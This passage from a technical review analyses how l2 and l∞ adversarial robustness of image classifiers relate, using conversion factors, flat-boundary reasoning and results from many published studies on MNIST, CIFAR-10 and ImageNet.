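All three CIFAR-10 factors are below the random-plane value of 44.2. If the boundaries were flat, the last column would roughly equal the density of their normal vectors, so the l∞-trained networks would have much sparser normal vectors than a random plane. The factors for these two networks are close to 15.9, the ratio of the customary budgets, so an l2 budget of 0.5 is about as demanding for them as an l∞ budget of 8/255. For the l2-trained network, the l2 budget is much less demanding than the l∞ budget.

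The l1 distances in the FMN paper also suggest uneven normal vectors. For a flat boundary, the l2 distance divided by the l1 distance equals the largest weight divided by the weights' l2 norm. This ratio is about 0.07 for a random plane in 3072 dimensions. Calculated from the median distances, it is 0.20 for both l∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks and 0.11 for the l2-trained one, so a few pixel values matter much more than the rest, especially after l∞ training.

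### How the factor depends on training

Scionis and colleagues provide a broader check with their 20 CIFAR-10 networks. They don't report distances, but they score each network in each norm using the area under its curve of robust accuracy against budget. This area is the network's average radius, with misclassified images counted as zero. The score is this area divided by the average radius of a hypothetical network that is as robust on each image as the best of the 20. A network's l2 score divided by its l∞ score is therefore its conversion factor times an unknown constant, which is the same for all 20 networks.

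One l∞-trained network gives a rough estimate of that constant. Its robust accuracy is almost the same at the two usual budgets, 63.3% in l2 and 62.6% in l∞, so its factor should be near 15.9. The last column of the table applies the resulting scale to the other networks.

| Norm used in training | Networks | l2 score / l∞ score | Approximate factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 11 | 0.62–0.81 | 14–19 |
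| l1, l2 and l∞ together | 1 | 1.32 | 31 |
| l0 (number of changed pixels) | 2 | 1.40–1.47 | 33–34 |
| l2 | 4 | 1.44–1.51 | 34–35 |
| l1 | 1 | 1.71 | 40 |

The table leaves out a twelfth l∞-trained network, whose radii are so small that rounding dominates its scores. In the other networks, as in the 2021 medians, the factor is about twice as large after l2 training as after l∞ training. Unequal attack strength is unlikely to explain this, because in both norms the attacks used for these scores together reached at least 99.4% of the best result from the researchers' whole pool, by their own measure.

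The formulas for flat boundaries suggest why training has this effect. An l∞ attack's effect grows with the l1 norm of the weights, so l∞ training favours weights with a small l1 norm. Statisticians penalise the same norm to obtain sparse weights. An l2 attack's effect depends on the l2 norm, so l2 training creates less pressure towards sparsity. An l1 attack's effect depends on the largest weight, so l1 training favours weights of similar size. These differences in density match the order in the table.

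But the training norm doesn't determine the factor on its own. Scionis and colleagues' ten ImageNet networks were all trained against l∞ attacks and have the same input size, yet their score ratios range from 0.49 to 1.19. Converting one network's l∞ results with another's factor could therefore give an answer that is wrong by 2.4 times.

Burfitt and colleagues varied only the dropout rate, so the most relevant comparison for their study would be between ordinary networks. The first table has only two, neither trained on CIFAR-10. Their values of 0.38 on MNIST and at least 0.56 on ImageNet don't show how much the factor changes when only the dropout rate does. A twofold difference between training norms would be a serious problem for Burfitt and colleagues' method, but it doesn't imply an equally large difference between dropout rates.

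### Differences between datasets

The factor should grow with √n, so the last column of the first table compares datasets more fairly. MNIST networks still have lower values in that column than CIFAR-10 networks with the same kind of training, partly because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

An attacker can't darken a black pixel or brighten a white one. Suppose a boundary is flat and randomly tilted, and every pixel is either black or white. Half of the pixels can then move only in the direction that doesn't help the attacker. With half as many useful weights, the l1 norm of the weights halves but their l2 norm falls only by a factor of √2. The conversion factor therefore falls by a factor of √2, from 22.3 to 15.8 for MNIST. If half of the pixels also had no effect on the network's output, for example those near the edges that are almost always black, the conversion factor would be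 about 11. This is close to the measured 10.5 for the ordinary network and 11.1 for the l2-trained one, but the agreement doesn't prove that these two effects explain the measurements.

The effect should be much smaller for CIFAR-10 photographs. If 5% of pixel values were at a limit, about 2.5% of the weights would be unusable, which would lower the factor by only 1%. Pixel limits therefore can't explain why l∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks have less than half the random-plane factor.

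The l∞-defended MNIST networks have factors far below what pixel limits alone would produce. For the certified network, a typical l2 perturbation has length 0.79. A successful perturbation must change at least one pixel by about 0.40, so that pixel accounts for at least a quarter of the squared length. For a random plane, the share would be just over 1%. The network resists small changes spread over many pixels, so the smallest successful l2 perturbation makes large changes to a few.

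Risse and colleagues found that datasets also differ in how far apart images of different classes are. The smallest l∞ distance between two such images is 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. The shape of the distance distribution varied much more between datasets in l∞ than in l1 or l2. They suggested that the results of l∞ training may therefore depend more on the data than those of l1 training. If so, a factor measured on one dataset would poorly predict the factor on another, even after correcting for √n.

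### Variation between images

A ratio of medians can hide large differences between images. Suppose three images have l∞ radii of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and l2 radii of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio of the medians is 0.6/0.03 = 20, but the individual ratios are 40, 20 and 10. The image most robust in one norm is also the least robust in the other.

The targeted attacks in the FMN paper are a partial test. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, so it usually has to go farther than an untargeted attack, which may produce any wrong class. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, the median l2 distance was 52% to 75% larger for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones.

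| Network | Untargeted factor | Targeted factor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 19.1 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞, extra images | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 37.9 | 37.3 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 10.5 | 11.3 |
| MNIST, l2 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| MNIST, adversarial, l∞ | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| MNIST, certified, l∞ | 2.0 | 3.3 |

The CIFAR-10 factors change by at most 11%, even though the attacks reach more distant parts of the boundary and often different classes. This suggests that the factor is roughly constant within each of these networks. In the l∞-defended MNIST networks, however, the factors rise by roughly 40% and 70%. These values are all medians, so even in the CIFAR-10 networks the factor could vary between images, if that variation averages out in the same way for both kinds of attack.

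Franceschi and colleagues came closer to an image-by-image comparison in an experiment designed for another purpose. They measured how coarsely they could round the brightness values of each of 8,000 ImageNet photographs before VGG-19's prediction changed, then plotted the number of bits each image needed against its l∞ radius.

Rounding errors behave roughly like random noise, and tolerance to such noise near a flat boundary is proportional to the l2 radius, so the plot indirectly compares the two radii for each image. The researchers' formula, which assumes a constant factor, predicted the number of bits well. But each bit changes the size of the rounding error by a factor of two, so the experiment is evidence against very large variation between images but couldn't have revealed variation of, say, 30%.

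Researchers could obtain the missing correlations without running new attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, stored the smallest distance each attack found for every image, along with the image's identifier. Dividing each image's l2 distance by its l∞ distance would give the distribution of this ratio within each network.

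### Density of the gradient

A more direct test of the flat-boundary formula would measure the density of the normal vector at each image's boundary point. None of these studies reports it, although some attacks already compute the quantities needed. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, an attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary by a plane. To estimate the distance to that plane, FAB computes the gradient's l1 norm for an l∞ attack and its l2 norm for an l2 attack. Computing both norms at the last step would give the density for each image with almost no extra computation.

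Franceschi and colleagues' rounding experiment allows only a rough estimate of the density. They allowed noise to change the answer 1.5% of the time. At that rate, the largest tolerable noise per pixel value for a flat boundary between two classes is about 0.80 · density · √n · r_∞. Their formula, with a constant fitted on MNIST, gives 0.41 · √n · r_∞, which agrees if the density is 0.51.

This estimate is too uncertain to rule out the random-plane density of 0.80, because the two differ by only about two thirds of a bit. The r_∞ values also come from DeepFool, which tends to overestimate distances and would make the density look too low. Still, a good match between the predictions and the measurements doesn't confirm that VGG-19's normal vectors are as dense as random ones, because densities of 0.5 and 0.8 would both fit reasonably well. Those densities would give conversion factors of about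 194 and 310.

### Similar curves and a reversed ranking

Risse and colleagues compared whole robustness curves in both norms for small CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They used PGD for l∞ and the Carlini–Wagner attack for l2. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of perturbation size and classification loss. Each network's curves looked much alike in the two norms. For example, a training method that pushes the decision boundary away from the training images gave better curves in both norms when it targeted l∞ than when it targeted l2.

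Yet the ranking of two other networks depended on the norm. Network A used the l2 version of that method, and network B used a version meant to protect against all lp norms by enlarging the l1 and l∞ margins together. A was more robust at an l∞ budget of 2/255, but B was more robust at an l2 budget of 0.1.

The choice of budgets alone could cause such a reversal, because robustness curves can also cross within one norm. Among their other networks, one with ordinary adversarial training had an l∞ error of 38% at 1/255, and one trained with a provable bound on the loss had an error of 43%. At 8/255 the first network had the higher error, 92% against 73%. A reversal between two norms therefore doesn't by itself prove that the networks have different conversion factors.

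The l∞ curves of A and B cross near 3/255. If both networks had the same constant factor, their l2 curves would cross at that factor times 3/255, which is 0.20 for a factor of 17 and 0.52 for a factor of 44. But B was already more robust than A at an l2 budget of 0.1. If the l2 curves cross only once, a shared factor would have to be below 8.5, less than half of any CIFAR-10 factor in the first table. More likely, the two networks have different factors, or at least one network's factor varies between images.

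This conclusion is less certain because the attacks differed. If PGD overestimated A's l∞ radii more than B's, for example, the true crossing point in l∞ would be lower and a larger shared factor would be possible. The curves' resemblance is also weak evidence for a constant factor. Any robustness curve starts at the network's ordinary error and rises to 100%, so two curves can look similar even if the ratio between their budgets changes considerably along the way.

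### Attacks of unequal strength

Attacks give only upper bounds on the radii, so differences in their strength distort the factor. For the l∞-trained MNIST network in the FMN paper, the Carlini–Wagner attack found a median l2 distance of 4.22, while FMN found 1.23. Using the Carlini–Wagner result would raise the factor from 3.7 to 12.8, slightly above the values for the ordinary and l2-trained networks. Brendel and colleagues had found an even smaller median, 1.15, for the same published network.

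On CIFAR-10, the attacks agree much more closely. For the first l∞-trained network, all five l2 medians lie between 0.61 and 0.67, and all three l∞ medians are 0.032 or 0.033. Dividing any of these l2 medians by any of the l∞ medians gives a factor between 18 and 21, so the choice of attack does not explain the gap between l∞-trained and l2-trained networks.

Cinà and colleagues measured attack strength more systematically by testing 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with a limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image. They compared the distances each implementation found with the smallest distance any of them found for the same image, and a score of 100% means that the attack always matched the smallest distance. On CIFAR-10, the best single attack scored 92.9% in l2 and 97.6% in l∞.

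These scores measure how far an attack's average distance exceeds the best average, as a fraction of the gap between that best average and a worst-case value. The worst-case value is the network's ordinary accuracy multiplied by the largest radius of any image. If the best average is a third of the worst-case value, the best l2 attack overestimates the average distance by 14% and the best l∞ attack by 5%, which would make the conversion factor about 9% too high. The error should be smaller for the 2021 medians, because the researchers tuned each attack separately for every image.

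The same attack can also perform differently in different software libraries. On ImageNet, an adaptive version of PGD scored 36.2% in l2 and 39.1% in l∞ with its original code, but 95.9% and 97% with another library's version. Cinà and colleagues noted that the two versions use different loss functions. Taking the l2 distance from one library and the l∞ distance from the other would give a badly wrong factor between the two distances, even on the same network.

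### Vanishing gradients

Cross-entropy, the usual loss function, can leave an attack without a usable gradient. Croce and Hein explain this by multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant, which doesn't move the decision boundary but makes the gradient of the loss almost zero at correctly classified images. If the correct class leads by 110 points, the gradient contains a factor of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

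An attack that follows this gradient then stops, and the image appears far from the boundary. FAB avoids this by using the difference between two scores, and Croce and Hein proved that rescaling the scores doesn't change FAB's result. FMN also uses a score difference. Comparing an l∞ distance from a cross-entropy attack with an l2 distance from a score-difference attack can therefore make the conversion factor too low.

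Burfitt and colleagues saw the problem in networks they trained well past the point of lowest test loss. At many points far from the boundary, the computed gradient was exactly zero. FGSM can follow a very small gradient but can't move if every entry is zero. They recommended a different attack for regions far from the training data.

Zero gradients affect the volume estimates even if the conversion factor is constant. A point that lies within the thin layer but has a zero gradient doesn't count as part of the layer, so the boundary's volume is underestimated. If one dropout rate produces more zero gradients than another, the networks could appear to differ in boundary volume when they differ only in how easily FGSM can attack them.

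## Overlap and direction of the perturbations

An l2 attack and an l∞ attack on the same image usually return perturbations that look different, and each perturbation often exceeds the other attack's budget. Attacks on a single flat boundary differ in the same ways, so these differences don't count against the shared-piece claim, although some researchers have concluded from them that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses of the network. A better test is whether the perturbations differ more than they would on a flat boundary.

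### Perturbations that fit both budgets

In *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) used PGD to attack small, normally trained convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They set a budget for each norm and counted how many perturbations made for one norm also fell within another norm's budget.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
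|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 budget | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| l2 budget | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| l∞ budget | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4/255 | 2/255 |
| l2 perturbations within the l∞ budget | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 16% |
| l∞ perturbations within the l2 budget | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| l1 perturbations within the l2 budget | 4.5% | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| l2 perturbations within the l1 budget | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| l1 perturbations within the l∞ budget | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
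| l∞ perturbations within the l1 budget | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Croce and Hein concluded that the attacks exploit very different regions of the input space. They based this mainly on comparing l1 and l∞, where no perturbation fitted both budgets. The evidence for l2 and l∞ is much weaker, since all the l2 perturbations on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST also fitted the l∞ budget.

The zeros for l∞ perturbations follow from arithmetic. An l∞ attack changes almost every pixel value by the full budget. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3072 values by 2/255 gives an l2 length of 0.43, more than four times the l2 budget, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. The zeros depend on the attack using its whole budget. If an image is at l2 distance 0.05 from a randomly oriented plane, the smallest l∞ perturbation that reaches the plane has an l2 length of 0.06, which is well within the l2 budget.

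The 100% figures are just as uninformative. On MNIST, an l2 perturbation of length 0.3 exceeds the l∞ budget only if a single pixel contributes more than a ninth of its squared length. For a random plane in 784 dimensions, the largest single-pixel share is usually between 1% and 2%.

The 16% for CIFAR-10 is more useful because it depends on how unevenly the perturbations spread over the pixels. About 96% of l2 perturbations would fit the l∞ budget if their entries were normally distributed, as for a random plane, but only about 0.1% would fit if the entries had a Laplace distribution. If the three colour values of each pixel also moved together, the Laplace figure would rise to about 11%, close to the measured 16%. The ratio between the l2 and l∞ budgets is the same for the traffic signs as for CIFAR-10, so the traffic-sign figure of 0.3% suggests that that network's perturbations are even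 more uneven.

The table also gives a lower limit on the conversion factor for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Every l2 perturbation had an l2 norm of at most 0.1 and an l1 norm above 2, so its l1 norm was more than 20 times its l2 norm. If the perturbations ran along the boundary's normal vector, as they would for a flat boundary, the conversion factor was above 20 at every image tested. The two l∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks in the 2021 measurements had factors of only 17 and 19.

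#### Balls of equal volume

*Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that if an l2 ball and an l∞ cube have the same volume, the fraction of that volume they share approaches zero as the dimension grows. The paper concludes that full protection against l∞ attacks doesn't guarantee any protection against l2 attacks.

That is true of classifiers in general, but protection can carry over even when the overlap is small. For CIFAR-10, a random plane just outside the cube is about 44 times the l∞ budget from the center, far outside the ball, whose radius is only about 27 times that budget. A classifier with this boundary withstands every l∞ perturbation in the cube and also every l2 perturbation in the ball, although the cube and the ball share almost no volume.

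### Recognising the type of attack

In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) built PROTECTOR, a defence that depends on telling l1, l2 and l∞ perturbations apart. A classifier predicts which type an image contains, and the system then passes the image to a network trained specifically against that type. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR beat earlier defences based on adversarial training by more than 5% when the attacker could choose any of the three norms. Maini and colleagues also proved, for a toy task, that the types of adversarial example follow different distributions.

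A classifier could tell perturbations from different attacks apart even if every attack crossed the same plane. The smallest l2 and l∞ perturbations that reach a plane differ in shape, and the smallest l1 perturbation changes only the pixel value with the largest weight. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, an l∞ attack changes each value by 8/255, while an l2 attack changes them by a root mean square of 2.3/255, so noise level alone would be enough to separate the two.

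Maini and colleagues proved that an attacker faces a trade-off between fooling the first stage and fooling the second. A random plane gives a simple version of this trade-off. Although both attackers target the same plane, an l∞ attacker needs about three times the budget to imitate the l2 attack, while an l2 attacker needs only 25% more to imitate the l∞ attack.

Other work on recognising attacks supports the same reading. *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2022) derives conditions under which both the clean input and the type of attack can be recovered from an attacked input, and tests the method on digits and faces. It assumes that the perturbations of each attack type lie in their own subspace. For a single plane, each subspace is a line, and the l2 and l∞ lines are 37° apart if the plane is randomly tilted.

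*Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks* applies a linear classifier to the output of an image encoder trained without labels. With only five pairs of clean and attacked pictures of house numbers, the classifier detected l∞ PGD attacks with more than 85% accuracy. With 25 examples of each type, it could also distinguish eight types of attack on ImageNet photographs. The classifier uses the encoder's output, not the attacked network's decision boundary, so its success must come from the visible pattern of the perturbation.

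l2 perturbations tend to follow the object in the picture, whereas l∞ perturbations look like even noise over the whole image. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) attributes this difference to how the attacks use the gradient. Both compute a gradient for every pixel, but the l∞ attack keeps little more than its sign, so a background pixel with a tiny gradient changes as much as a pixel in the middle of the object.

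Perturbation types also form a continuous range. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) derives the best single step for every lp norm from l2 to l∞. The l4 step, for example, is proportional to the cube root of each gradient entry. For a random plane, the l4 step is 22° from the l2 step and 17° from the l∞ step. All of these steps lead toward the same plane, so any division of them into types depends on a chosen cutoff.

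### Differences that a flat boundary would not explain

The shared-piece claim fails for an image if the smallest l2 and l∞ perturbations lead to different wrong classes. With ten classes, this can happen even if all the boundaries are flat, but it should be rare if they are also randomly tilted. The conversion factors of random planes differ by only about half a percent, so the two attacks would reach different classes only if the two nearest planes were almost equally far away. Frequent disagreement would suggest either that the boundary is curved or that the planes towards different classes differ in density. A fair test should also count how often two runs of the same l2 attack disagree, because an imperfect search can end at a class other than the nearest one.

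Two perturbations can also reach the same wrong class through different pieces of its boundary. The boundary's normal vectors at the two end points would then usually point in clearly different directions.

For a flat boundary, the cosine of the angle between the two perturbations equals the density of the normal vector, so the angle is informative only when compared with that density. Mehouachi and Jabari give the same relation for single steps based on the loss gradient at an image, writing the cosine as √(PR₁ / n), where the "participation ratio" PR₁ measures roughly how many pixel values contribute to the gradient. For a flat boundary, PR₁ is the square of the conversion factor.

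The l2 and l∞ perturbations can therefore point in very different directions even when the decision boundary is flat. If the boundaries of the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2021 measurements were flat, their conversion factors would imply an angle of about 47° for the l2-trained network and 70° to 72° for the two l∞-trained ones. A measured angle of 70° would be strong evidence against a flat boundary in a network whose normal vectors point in random directions, but in the l∞-trained networks it is about what a flat boundary would produce.

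#### Counting adversarial directions

Another possible test is to count how many perpendicular perturbations fool a network under each norm. But the count can depend heavily on the norm even for a single plane. In l2, an attacker with budget ε can find at most (ε / r_2)² perpendicular perturbations that reach the plane, rounded down. That is one at a budget equal to the radius, four at twice the radius and 100 at ten times the radius. (The attacker has to tilt every perturbation equally towards the plane. A search that takes the shortest perturbation first finds only one, because every perpendicular direction then runs parallel to the plane.)

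In l∞, the upper limit is

(ε / r_∞)² / density²

because a perturbation of a given l∞ norm can have a much greater l2 length. For a random plane, this limit is about 1.6 times the l2 limit if both budgets are the same multiple of their radii.

The difference is large for a sparse normal vector. Suppose that only one of 3072 pixel values affects the classifier and the budget equals the radius. An l2 attacker has one successful direction, while an l∞ attacker who could ignore the limits on brightness would have 3072 perpendicular ones. Each l∞ perturbation changes the important value by the full budget, and the attacker chooses the changes to the other values to make the perturbations perpendicular. Finding more l∞ directions than the 50 per image that Paiton and colleagues found in l2 would therefore not imply a different boundary.

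### Attacks compared on the same images

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, compared three attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) usually repeats FGSM's sign step within an l∞ budget, while Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool usually minimise l2 length. For each photograph and attack, the researchers averaged 2,700 perturbations, computed from ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph on each of 270 networks. The averages resembled the object in the photograph with its contrast reversed. People who saw only the averaged BIM perturbations chose the right class from 20 options 80.7% of the time.

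Within the outline of the object, the cosines between the three attacks' averaged perturbations were between 0.43 and 0.64. Random vectors with this many dimensions would have a cosine close to zero, so the attacks clearly have something in common. It is hard to say whether 0.43 is lower than a flat boundary would give, because the density of the networks' normal vectors is unknown and averaging over 270 networks removes whatever is specific to any one boundary. The cosine between Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool was at most 0.64, even though two exact l2 attacks on the same image should return the same perturbation. Differences between attack algorithms may therefore matter as much as differences between norms.

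Menn and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to converting perturbations from one norm to the other. They replaced every entry of a perturbation with plus or minus 0.02, according to its sign, and added the result to the photograph. If the decision boundary is flat, this turns the smallest l2 perturbation into one in the best l∞ direction. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the clean photographs correctly, but only 13.2% of those altered with the signs of the averaged BIM perturbations. The signs of the Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool perturbations had similar effects.

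The sign pattern of an l2 perturbation works as an l∞ attack, as expected for a flat boundary. But the test is lenient, because changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour photograph by 0.02 produces an l2 length of 7.8, and perturbations that large could succeed well beyond the nearest piece of the boundary.

The attacks also all lowered accuracy mainly through the part of the perturbation that covered the object, even though an l∞ perturbation may look like even noise. When Menn and colleagues kept only the signs within the object's outline, accuracy fell to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. When they kept only the signs in the background, it fell to between 60.6% and 69.0%.

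#### Predicted brain responses

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, attacked models of the human visual system. Each model uses the features of an image network to predict how strongly a voxel, a small block of brain tissue in a scan, responds to a picture. The researchers measured how far a perturbation could shift the predicted response with a budget of 5 in l2 or 3/255 in l∞. They chose these budgets to be roughly equal under the worst-case √n rule.

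The shifts under the two norms had a correlation of 0.97 across models, people, brain regions and voxels. The models' sensitivity ranking changed slightly with the norm, but the general pattern stayed the same. Under both norms, perturbations made for one ordinary model had little effect on the others, whereas those made for adversarially trained models transferred better.

This experiment has no decision boundary, but the same formulas apply. If the predicted response is nearly linear, the largest shift is proportional to the gradient's l2 norm for an l2 attack and to its l1 norm for an l∞ attack. A high correlation therefore suggests that the ratio of these norms, which serves as the conversion factor, is fairly stable.

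How stable the ratio is depends on how much the sensitivities vary. If their standard deviation equals their mean, and the ratio varies independently of them, a correlation of 0.97 allows the ratio to have a standard deviation of about 18% of its mean. A greater spread in sensitivity would allow the ratio to vary more. The correlation also compares voxels rather than individual images, so differences between images may partly average out. McNeal and Ratan Murty used l2-trained networks for the l2 attacks and l∞-trained networks for the l∞ attacks, so the result doesn't contradict the large effect of the training norm on the conversion factor.

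#### A test of the sign direction

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) studied 48 small networks trained on MNIST. They measured how far attacks moved each image's representation in the last hidden layer, relative to the typical distance between two clean images. When each defended network faced the attack it had trained against, the l∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy. Yet at the three largest budgets, their representations moved further, on average over all three attacks, than those of the other defended networks.

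The attacks that Ismalej and colleagues call l2 and l∞ both step along the plain gradient and differ only in how far they go, so this is not a comparison of l2 and l∞ directions. Only their third attack, FGSM, follows the signs of the gradient. At a budget of 8/255, the average l2 length was 0.67 for FGSM and 0.16 for the l∞ attack, so the l∞-trained networks were trained and tested on much weaker perturbations than FGSM's. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets made some tests harder than others.

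Their published lengths and accuracies do allow a comparison of the gradient and sign directions on an undefended network. If the network is nearly linear, a step along the signs is less effective than a step of the same l2 length along the gradient, by a factor equal to the density. Some pixels can't change in the step's direction because they are already black or white, so only the density over the remaining pixels matters. After the pixel limits are applied, the gradient steps have an l1 norm about 15.4 times their l2 norm, and FGSM changes about 455 of the 784 pixels. The density is therefore 15.4 / √455, or 0.72.

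The table compares this prediction with the accuracy the network lost. The third column gives the length of the gradient step that would lower accuracy by the same amount, interpolated between the published values.

| FGSM budget | Accuracy lost | Equivalent gradient step (l2) | FGSM step (l2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 3.9 points | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.70 |
| 4/255 | 8.7 points | 0.237 | 0.335 | 0.71 |
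| 8/255 | 23.2 points | 0.461 | 0.666 | 0.69 |

All three ratios are within about 4% of the prediction. If the boundary had bent strongly towards the images along the sign direction, FGSM would have done better than the density implies, and the ratio would have been higher. At these distances, the boundary seems nearly flat between the two directions.

The agreement is less certain than it appears, because Ismalej and colleagues report one average length for each attack and budget rather than one for each network. The networks are also small, with two hidden layers, and were trained on 1,000 images. A single step along the signs may also miss the smallest l∞ perturbation, which could lie at a different corner of the cube.

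## Training for one norm and testing in the other

On handwritten digits, training against l∞ attacks can quadruple a network's typical l∞ radius while barely changing its l2 radius, so no single constant links l2 and l∞ robustness for all networks. On colour photographs, training for either norm improves robustness in both, but by unequal amounts, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the perturbation budgets used in the test.

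### Six classifiers of handwritten digits

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues ran many attacks on six MNIST classifiers and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The l∞-trained network in the table is the one Mądry and colleagues published.

| Classifier | Accuracy, l2 budget 1.5 | Accuracy, l∞ budget 0.3 | Median r_2 | Median r_∞ | Ratio |
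|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8% | 0% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 14 |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 3% | 64% | 0.9 | 0.34 | 2.6 |
| l∞-trained network | 35% | 88% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 53% | 22% | 1.5 | 0.19 | 7.9 |
| Analysis by synthesis (ABS) | 80% | 8% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 10 |
| ABS, rounded pixels | 39% | 77% | 1.3 | 0.44 | 3.0 |

The l∞-trained network's median l∞ radius is about four times that of the ordinary network. If the ratio of l2 to l∞ radius were the same for both networks, the l∞-trained network's median l2 radius would be about 4.7, but it is 1.4.

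Rounding every pixel to black or white before classification gives the same l∞ radius, 0.34, without any adversarial training. Rounding cancels any change of less than half the brightness range to a pixel that is fully black or white. An l2 attacker can get around this by concentrating the change on a few pixels, since a change of l2 length 0.9 can move three pixels by half the range.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found a similar mechanism inside the l∞-trained network. Three filters in its first layer output zero until a pixel's brightness passes 0.3 or 0.7, then outweigh all the other filters. An l∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can't raise a black pixel above 0.3, but an l2 attack can raise a few pixels above it.

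These thresholds also make gradient-based l2 attacks unreliable, because the gradient through an inactive filter is zero. Tramèr and Boneh trained their own l∞-robust network and attacked it with an l2 budget of 2. Its accuracy was 78.1% under PGD, slightly higher than the 74.7% of a network trained for l2, but fell to 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels.

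ABS, the design that Schott and colleagues proposed, learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model best fits the image. It is more robust than the ordinary network in both norms, with a median l2 radius about twice as large and a median l∞ radius almost three times as large. Its accuracy is 80% at the l2 budget of 1.5 but 8% at the l∞ budget of 0.3. The accuracies differ so much because the l2 budget is below its median l2 radius while the l∞ budget is above its median l∞ radius, so the gap is not evidence of a severe conflict between the norms.

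### A model in which two norms must conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for some data no classifier can be robust in two norms at once. They used the model described earlier, with one strong feature and many noisy weak features that are shifted towards the label by η.

The l∞ attacker has a budget of 2η, and the l1 attacker has a budget of 2. The l∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by 2η against the label, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The l1 attacker can't shift so many features by that much, but it can flip the strong one.

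The conflict arises for inputs whose strong feature points to class +1 and whose weak features point to class −1. Such an input may come from class +1 after the l∞ attack or from class −1 after the l1 attack. The attacked inputs from the two classes have identical distributions, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any label it assigns is wrong for one of the classes. The same is true of inputs with the opposite pattern.

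Because the two classes are equally common, a classifier's accuracies under these two attacks add up to 100%. Its average accuracy is therefore 50%, no better than always answering +1. Stronger attacks within the same budgets can only lower the average.

Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to any pair of norms lp and lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2. This covers l1 with l∞ but not l2 with l∞, because the formula pairs l2 only with itself.

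The proof nevertheless works for l2 and l∞ at some budgets. The l1 attacker changes a single feature by 2, which also has an l2 length of 2. An l2 attacker with a budget of 2 can therefore make the same change, so the l2 and l∞ accuracies again can't add up to more than 100%.

With 3071 weak features and η = 0.054, a classifier that averages the weak features keeps 84% accuracy at an l2 budget of 2, but only 0.1% at an l∞ budget of 0.108. A classifier that uses only the strong feature loses no accuracy at the l∞ budget but all of it at the l2 budget. At a quarter of both budgets, the averaging classifier keeps 99% accuracy in l2 and 93% in l∞. The norms conflict in this model only when the budgets are large enough to erase a feature, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the usual budgets are large enough to erase features in photographs.

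### Joint training on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Tramèr and Boneh looked for the same conflict in real networks by training some against one norm and others against several. They used two joint methods for training against several norms, one that trains on only the most damaging perturbation of each image and one that trains on all of them. The last column of the table gives the union accuracy, the share of images the network classifies correctly under the attacks in all three norms.

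| MNIST network's training | l∞, 0.3 | l2, 2 | l1, 10 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| l∞ | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| l2 | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| l1 | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Joint, all perturbations | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Joint, most damaging | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |

Training for l2 can also improve l∞ robustness, despite an accuracy of only 0.4% under l∞ attack. In the median radii from 2021, an l2-trained MNIST network had 1.8 times the l2 radius and 1.7 times the l∞ radius of an ordinary network, almost exactly as expected if the two networks share a conversion factor between the norms. Both l∞ medians were below 0.3, so a test at that budget would largely miss the gain. On MNIST, l2 training therefore preserves the conversion factor, while l∞ training lowers it drastically.

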